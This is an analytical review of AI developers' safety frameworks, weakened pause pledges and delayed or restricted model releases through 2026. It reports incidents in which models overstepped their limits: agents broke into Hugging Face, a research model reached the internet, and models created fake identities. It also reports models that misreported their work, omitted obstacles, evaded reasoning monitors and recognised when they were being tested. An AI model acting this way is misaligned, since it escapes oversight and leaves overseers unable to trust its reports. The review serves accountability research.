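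Seven well-informed reviewers judged the companies, and the panel was not neutral about the industry. One member, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers also marked companies down for military work, which some readers would count in a company's favour. A panel that thought catastrophe unlikely would probably have graded companies higher on existential safety, though perhaps not on whether they have a whistleblowing policy. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

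A company's score depends as much on the grading scale as on the grader. The panel gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework and SaferAI gave an earlier version 34 per cent, yet both ranked Anthropic first. All three scorecards favour the large American developers, but their agreement is not strong confirmation, because they rely heavily on the same public documents and all reward disclosure.

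### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer of open models can't monitor how people use their copies, add a filter later or withdraw a dangerous version, so it will score worse on criteria that assume such control. The three Chinese companies in the index also make open models, and all three ranked in the bottom five.

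The objection applies to only part of the grade. An open developer can still test a model before release, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Testing before release is arguably more important for a model that nobody can recall. Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, though the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had tried many times to reach the company. Regrading all nine companies on only the indicators that apply equally to open and closed models could settle the matter.

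Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey either, and they are in the bottom four with Mistral. It isn't possible to tell from the ranking whether companies lost points that their conduct deserved by not replying, or didn't reply because they had little to report.

### How companies respond to scores

The institute wants its index to pressure companies through their reputations, and some evidence suggests that companies notice. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for the institute that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. The SaferAI researchers cite earlier work suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

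Answering a survey is a modest response. Meta went further by publishing a more detailed safety framework, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the changes may have been due to the law rather than the rankings. Any pressure from the rankings was also limited, since companies near the top weakened their pledges to pause while the institute was grading them.

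Companies could also use rankings as advertising. A company that ranks first with a C+ can truthfully claim first place, which sounds better, without mentioning its grade. The AFP story published by NDTV opened with Anthropic's first place, then reported that the industry as a whole was failing. But a high rank doesn't guarantee good publicity. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the broken promises instead.

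The institute tells each company how to improve its next score "with relatively modest effort". Companies could follow some of the advice by doing little more than publishing a document, such as a whistleblowing policy. Other recommendations would take real power away from managers, such as the one that OpenAI's leaders give up their ability to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. That change would be much better evidence that scoring changes conduct than another half-point gain in OpenAI's index score.

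## How companies' pledges to pause have changed

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised four companies for weakening their pledges to pause, but the companies' scores barely reflected this criticism. The policies themselves are a better guide to what changed. Anthropic's is the easiest to follow because the company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and logs its changes.

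### Anthropic's promise, then and now

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic aspires to follow these recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

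| Provision | Versions 1 and 2 (2023–2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise "strongly consider" pausing |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (from 2024) | The same two; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks |
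| Competitors | Safeguards required whatever rivals did, by Anthropic's own account | Rivals' conduct determines whether a delay is compulsory |
| Outside checking | Expert input on tests and safeguards (from 2024) | Public review of risk reports in some cases; yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures |
| Notice of changes | Public page of updates (from 2024) | New text published by the day it takes effect |

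The last row means Anthropic can change a commitment and tell the public on the same day. The board has to approve the change and consult the Trust, but nobody outside the company gets a chance to object first. Anthropic added the phrase "strongly consider" in the spring, after readers asked whether version 3.0 still left room for other pauses. The phrase gives outsiders little to check, since a company can always say it considered a pause and decided against it.

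Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a lone pause could backfire. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument holds only if rivals are distinctly less careful and a careful company at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its own models add. In Gan's race model, by contrast, the risk of catastrophe falls even when one laboratory slows down alone. But the model assumes three similar laboratories, so it can't address Anthropic's worry about differences between developers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, thought the company's efforts were genuine but its reasoning was dangerous.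 "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", he told AFP (via CTV News). Any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason the same way, and probably most do.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar ...", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. However, lawyers try to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show how large this effect is.

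### Restraint that depends on rivals

Anthropic now has to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until it matches their level of safety.

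The policy requires no delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless or secretive, which seems the most likely case.

Even the first situation would not last long, because a pause lets rivals catch up. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were that long, its duty to wait would end after about four months, whether or not it had contained the risk.

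A competitor clause protects a careful company from losing its market to a careless one. But when several companies have such a clause, one company's release can end the commitments of all the others. Suppose five developers each promise to hold back for as long as all the others do. If one releases its model anyway, the other four can release theirs without breaking their promises, including any that would have been willing to keep waiting.

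Doubt about a rival's safety can produce the same result even if no rival defects. If each of four rivals has an 80 per cent chance of convincing Anthropic that its own model is safe, and the chances are independent, all four succeed only 41 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, Anthropic has no duty to match them. Anthropic objected to pausing alone because the least careful developer would set the pace, but a clause that depends on every rival lets that same developer end everyone's restraint.

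The Decoder reported that OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. When rivals' actions are unknown, this wording favours restraint, whereas Anthropic's favours going ahead because its duty to delay begins only once it has evidence about its rivals. This comparison assumes that OpenAI would strictly apply its condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

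Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In its first framework, from the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce.

Version 3.0 also let Anthropic argue that its models add little to a danger that rivals have already created. Its 2023 policy had ruled out such comparisons as grounds for a lower safety level. Small additions to risk can add up. Suppose the first dangerous model creates 100 units of risk and ten later developers each add 5. Each of the ten can truthfully say that its contribution is small, but together they raise the total by half. To make this argument, Anthropic must publish the comparison with competitors, report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and get the approval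 of its board and the Trust.

However, the clause also commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so. If several companies made such promises, good practices could spread among them, as long as those practices were inexpensive.

### What Anthropic offered in exchange

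Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers what its models can do, what protects against misuse and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. Outside reviewers cannot have a financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and the reviewers have needed its approval. These powers put real limits on the executives' discretion.

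Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safety work, which the company says are "not hard commitments". It has met some of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. This goal was demanding because the system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, who get paid for finding such weaknesses. Another goal, which Anthropic declared complete in April, was less demanding because it required the company to launch some ambitious security research projects but not to get results from them.

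The first big test of outside review came in the autumn. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's claim that its models had not yet reached the threshold for automated AI research. METR received internal test scores and information about how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

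METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact the review and removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is still much better than having to trust Anthropic's.

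A change in Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator suggests that METR's review mattered. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in the filing that it might be approaching the threshold. METR published its review on 5 November. In the version of 10 November, Anthropic treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on one by Gizmodo. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, also reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy. METR's findings may have persuaded the company. Its lawyers may also have worried about a prospectus that an outside expert had just contradicted.

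Reaching the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic thinks a developer at this point should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the leading states could not do catastrophic harm by stealing its model, and that its own staff, up to the chief executive, could not misuse it. Anthropic's own commitments are narrower. It commits to ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better internal red-teaming and risk reports with outside review. Under the first policy, lacking the necessary safeguards would have been a reason to stop.

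### Loosened before or after a model came close

Defenders describe these revisions as learning, while critics describe them as retreat. The timing of a revision should help to show which it is, because a company that finds a rule inconvenient will tend to change it just before it applies, whereas one that learns the rule is misguided can change it at any time.

| Change | What was happening |
|---|---|
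| October 2024: Anthropic moves its regular tests from every three months to every six | The latest tests had finished three days late |
| March 2025: Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | The first model under level 3 safeguards was less than two months away |
| April 2025: OpenAI stops treating mass manipulation as a critical risk | OpenAI had rated its o1 model one step below the level that barred release |
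| May 2025: Anthropic exempts more kinds of insider from its level 3 security standard | The level 3 model launched eight days later |
| February 2026: Anthropic ends its promise to pause alone | Two weeks earlier, it had called a research threshold increasingly difficult to rule out |
| July 2026: Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated research | A week later came the date on which METR thinks the models may already have crossed it |

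This pattern is weaker evidence against the companies than it seems. Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026 alone, and with so many revisions and new models, some would fall close together by chance. A company also learns most about a threshold when a model gets near it, and rules can become stricter at that point too. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework after early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 per cent more computing power.

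The reason a company gives for a change is therefore as useful as the date. Anthropic justified exempting insiders by the danger itself. The level 3 standard mainly guards against large numbers of people getting help with weapons, and Anthropic argued that they were more likely to get it by tricking the model than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Outsiders can assess that argument, and it would have been equally strong a year earlier. The exemption still weakened a standard that the company was about to have to meet.

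Anthropic's reason for ending its pledge to pause alone concerned competitors. Campos and Hubinger were already debating that problem in 2023, so Anthropic can hardly have discovered it in 2026. It may have learned something about politics, such as how slowly governments and rivals were following its example. The old policy would probably not have stopped any model that February. Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the company had the risks of misaligned models under control, and Anthropic had just published a similar report. The rewrite removed a constraint on future models, which had been the policy's main subject from the start.

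The July change is harder to classify. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If the models' effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold, or two years' growth in one. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the overall rate must actually rise. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at its old speed and the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI was doing far more of the work. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend would be more likely to continue than to accelerate, which is sensible if runaway acceleration is the danger. Four months later, it treated the narrower threshold as reached anyway, so the change at most delayed the warning.

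Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI later listed harmful manipulation again among the risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote for its legal duties. Anthropic also uses separate documents for some legal requirements. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's document contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

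Calvin also counted version 3 among the signs that Anthropic had abandoned its principles. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including strict biological filters and the delay of a model called Mythos. His examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds a model back without having promised to, but customers, rivals and governments cannot plan around voluntary restraint. Amodei himself wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the risk depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

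### Late documents and missed deadlines

Companies have also fallen short of commitments that were still in force. In a review of its first year under its commitments, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily and judged that they had posed minimal risk at most. It also relaxed the rules on timing and on the margin, so the same conduct would no longer count as a breach. A three-day delay is trivial, and rushing tests may well make them worse. But a company that judges its own compliance and can also change the rules will rarely stay in breach for long.

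The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as a release. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. The company said that the first version was experimental and that documentation would come with the full release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Delaying the documentation would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers, but Google had opened the experimental version to the general public within days, which exposed people to the same risks as any other launch.

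xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a simpler deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The date passed in May without a public explanation, and the framework appeared in August. In the meantime xAI had released Grok 4, its most capable model until then.

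## Releases that were delayed, restricted or cancelled

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have launched models with restrictions that made them less useful, stopped training runs and cancelled a release. These decisions contrast with the rewritten rules and late documents, which suggest that developers give way when a safeguard becomes inconvenient. They are the strongest evidence against the claim that safety measures constrain nothing.

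The table lists the main cases up to December 2026. Some involve reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Case | Trigger | Safeguard and what it changed | How long | What followed | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Threshold that Anthropic had not ruled out | Stronger filters and security at launch | No announced delay | On sale from launch | Readers of Anthropic's own report |
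| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" rating for biology | Extra safeguards at launch | No announced delay | On sale from launch | Testers OpenAI invited |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at cyberattacks | Access for selected organisations only | About two months | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached customers in June | Organisations with access |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government order | No access for any customer | 19 days | Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July | Any customer |
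| OpenAI's first training pause, summer 2026 | Hugging Face incident | No reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Training resumed under stricter controls | OpenAI named nobody |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible "Critical" rating for cyberattacks | Slower development; strongest cyber functions for testers only | 27 days from warning to launch | On sale from September | Two outside testing bodies |
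| Anthropic's riskier training environments, August 2026 | Security incidents in testing | Training in those environments paused | Several weeks | Anthropic's products stayed on sale | Readers of Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | Research model reached the internet | No reinforcement learning or internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access | METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review |
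| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | October launch cancelled | Permanent for this version | GPT-6.2 Astra on sale 50 days later | Readers of OpenAI's statements |

### Thresholds set in advance

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required level 3 protections for any model that had reached a danger threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be well below one. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 at launch without yet knowing whether the model needed them. Level 3 security is meant to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing, while the earlier level 2 security guarded against opportunistic thieves.

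Critics in the 2023 dispute wanted developers to show that a model was safe before going ahead. Anthropic's rule met this demand to a small extent, because it required stronger safeguards when there was doubt about a model. But that doubt affected only which safeguards applied, not whether Anthropic could sell the model.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections caused no announced delay because the company had prepared them early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided to start on them while its most recent model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. Delay is therefore a poor measure of constraint, because a developer that anticipates a threshold can launch on time with the same filters that would delay a developer that started late.

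OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which uses websites and software on a person's behalf. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the product as "High" for biology and added safeguards, though it had no firm evidence that the product could help a novice cause serious harm. In November 2026 it gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to their system card (OpenAI's equivalent of a model card), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. By then "High" in biology was a normal rating for a model on sale.

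On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

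A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two unreported flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath.

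A rule written in advance changed what OpenAI did after a test result, which the strongest critics say does not happen. It is harder to tell how much the rule changed. OpenAI had announced no launch date, so the 27 days between the warning and the launch do not measure the delay. OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra was dangerous and whether the safeguards were good enough, and it published both decisions in the same post, two days before the launch.

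OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model does what people intend) by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Their findings could inform OpenAI's decision about the launch, but neither body had the power to stop it.

### Incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had still not been moved to more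 secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training took no product off the market. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued throughout. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delay to research, which is likely to have cost far more.

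OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but OpenAI found no easy way for them to escape without its monitors detecting them.

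The second pause can support either side. It shows that OpenAI was willing to stop its most valuable work twice in one summer. It also shows that the controls OpenAI considered sufficient to restart training in August were inadequate, and that OpenAI found many of the flaws only after another model had got out.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

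Anthropic had similar problems but at first responded differently. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, such as attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). These counts don't show which company's models are more dangerous, since the number of tests for each may have differed. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That month it did pause some of its riskier training environments, a narrower step than OpenAI's.

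Two companies with comparable incidents therefore each decided what to stop and for how long, and their decisions differed. Outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with a written threshold, but after an incident they mostly have to judge whether the response seems proportionate without knowing much about what happened inside the company.

The training pauses delayed future deployment but did not affect models already deployed. Pausing training was the right way to target risks that come from a model's behavior during training, because taking ChatGPT offline would not have stopped a research model from escaping its test environment.

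### A government order

Claude Fable 5 is the only model in the table that was already on general sale when customers lost access to it, and Anthropic did not choose to withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, a US government export-control directive required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

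CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they now need controls to establish their users' nationality.

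The government cited its national security powers, but its letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026). The letter therefore gives no basis for judging whether the suspension reduced a real danger. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Its other models stayed on sale throughout.

The suspension lasted 19 days and reduced deployment more abruptly than any company policy had. It is not evidence for voluntary frameworks, since Anthropic was obeying an order. It may also have influenced later decisions that look voluntary. When OpenAI slowed Astra eight weeks later, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. The overnight suspension of two of its main rival's models had given OpenAI a good reason to do so, whatever its own framework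 required.

### Decisions that no threshold required

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Those organisations could use it to look for weaknesses in their own software. Two months later, customers could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction thus gave defenders some time, but over the whole year it mainly postponed deployment. Amodei cited the delay when he defended the company's record.

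GPT-6.1 Astra is the harder case for critics because OpenAI cancelled its planned October launch. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement at working without human help.

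These are both safety problems and product defects. A business that pays for an agent to work alone does not want one that misreports its work, so commercial interest and safety favoured the same decision. No developer has publicly given a commercial reason for any of the restrictions in the table, though there may have been some. A company short of computing power, for example, might be content to offer an expensive model to only a few customers.

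OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for the cancelled GPT-6.1, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If GPT-6.1 had come out in October, customers would have had an improved Astra 17 to 47 days sooner.

Whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed matters for the entrenchment claim, but the system card passages that thezvi quotes don't settle it. On most alignment evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

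GPT-6.2 could still be a great improvement on GPT-6.1, since all these comparisons are with GPT-6. OpenAI could show whether it is by publishing the cancelled model's scores on the same tests. If GPT-6.1 omitted obstacles in, say, 30 per cent of its reports and GPT-6.2 in 8 per cent, the cancellation achieved something substantial. If the figures were 10 and 8 per cent, OpenAI would have to explain why only GPT-6.1 was unacceptable.

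### Staged release

A staged release gives different users access to different capabilities. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refuses to perform those functions.

The restriction had some effect. On OpenAI's test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra let through 8.5 per cent of requests, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also accepted some disruption to paying customers, which a company that cared only about sales would not choose. It warned them that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security, and that it expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted.

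In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and planted a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried it in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran this test with its cyber safeguards inactive, so the difference came from the models themselves. Astra had learned from an incident in which the danger was plain, and OpenAI had most reason to train for a test modelled on that incident, so the result is weaker evidence about situations that nobody has thought of yet.

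OpenAI's framework would not have allowed it to sell Astra without the same safeguards, so they also entrenched deployment, in the neutral sense. As with the hypothetical pathogen filter, growth in use could cancel the safety gain. A nearly fivefold rise in attempts at cyber misuse would be enough, and OpenAI has not published the number of attempts. Each successful attempt might also do more damage than before, because Astra is far better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the release also has a defensive benefit, because defenders who get the strongest functions before others do can repair flaws before attackers find them.

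What OpenAI did next gives critics their best argument about staged release. In August, the possibility of a Critical rating was a reason to slow development. By late November, three and a half months later, OpenAI was putting a model rated Critical into ordinary chat for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to Geekweek's Polish report *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. Microsoft was offering GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in its office and programming products.

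This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI lowered its standards, because the rating describes what the model could do, not what it will do for a subscriber, and OpenAI could reuse safeguards it had already built. But reaching the highest threshold in the framework no longer stops a release by itself. Deployment now depends on the quality of the safeguards, which OpenAI assesses itself. The November system card reports that the new models had become easier to jailbreak in testing and that OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response. thezvi judged that this only partly fixed the problem.

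GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. thezvi credited OpenAI for admitting this but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered.

A staged release is a real restriction on the company, rather than a marketing schedule, if access to the strongest cyber functions widens only when tests show that a larger group can have them safely. If access widens on a date fixed beforehand, the stages only slow the launch.

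### Growth during the pauses

Use of OpenAI's products did not visibly decline. In October, the month training restarted, OpenAI made GPT-6 available to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to Geekweek. Altman had claimed 800 million weekly users a year earlier. Both figures are unaudited and may not measure the same thing, but if they do, the number of users grew by half.

OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, during the second pause. A pause in training does not prevent the release of models that are already trained. In November, OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 as producing better work at lower cost in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and a lower price usually leads to more use.

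Revenue responds slowly to a training pause for the same reason. A developer earns its money from the models it already sells, so pausing some kinds of training for 25 days costs it little income until the next model is late. Suspending Fable 5 affected revenue more directly because customers could not pay to use it, although some may have switched to Anthropic's other models. Investors still had high expectations. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, an unaudited figure that reflects what investors hope to earn rather than what the company has earned. By then, OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until the following year, while Anthropic's was days away.

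These companies kept growing during the pauses, so they did not give up expansion for safety. The safety measures did not necessarily cause the growth, and use might have grown faster without them. So far, developers appear to have found safeguards they can combine with rapid expansion.

### What companies choose to announce

All of this evidence has a selection problem, because outsiders mostly learn about restraint when a company announces it or a journalist finds out. If a developer considers 20 releases in a year, delays two for safety and announces both delays, someone collecting cases of restraint will count those two and miss the 18 that went ahead without delay. The table has the same problem, because it leaves out every release that went ahead as planned with a known problem.

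Some restraint may also be missing from the public record. A developer that quietly drops a dangerous line of research, or never trains a model because its framework would forbid the release, has nothing to announce. Opus 4 was almost such a case, since outsiders would not have known about the early preparation if Anthropic had not written about it.

Companies have reasons to publicise some kinds of restraint more than others. A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release is also advertising the model's power to customers and investors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares when they issued their August statements. Admitting that a model lies about its work is less flattering, so the cancellation of GPT-6.1 is more credible as a sacrifice than the warnings about Astra's power. Some disclosures were hardly optional, since OpenAI would have found it difficult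 to stay silent after its agents broke into another company.

It is also unclear what each company would have done without the safeguard. Only GPT-6.1 had a reported launch month to compare with. For the others, the delay could be anything from nothing to several months. Astra might have been ready in July, or OpenAI might have needed most of August to finish it anyway, in which case the safeguards ran alongside ordinary work and added little delay.

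An auditor could do much to show whether safety results change release dates by recording each planned date before safety tests begin, and then every change and the reason for it. The record would have to include releases that went ahead on schedule. Companies could keep the dates confidential until after the launch, so that rivals learn nothing useful, and publish only how often a safety result changed a date and by how many days.

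## Studies of how AI companies influence policy

A developer can delay a release on its own, but it has to persuade other people to change a law. Researchers have tried to observe that persuasion by interviewing policy experts, classifying news stories, analysing companies' comments to regulators and coding Senate testimony. Disclosure records also show what companies spend and whom they hire. These sources provide evidence of attempts to influence policy, but they don't measure how far a rule changed as a result, which is needed to support a charge of regulatory capture.

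### What policy experts report

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, grant-makers and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

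| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---:|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
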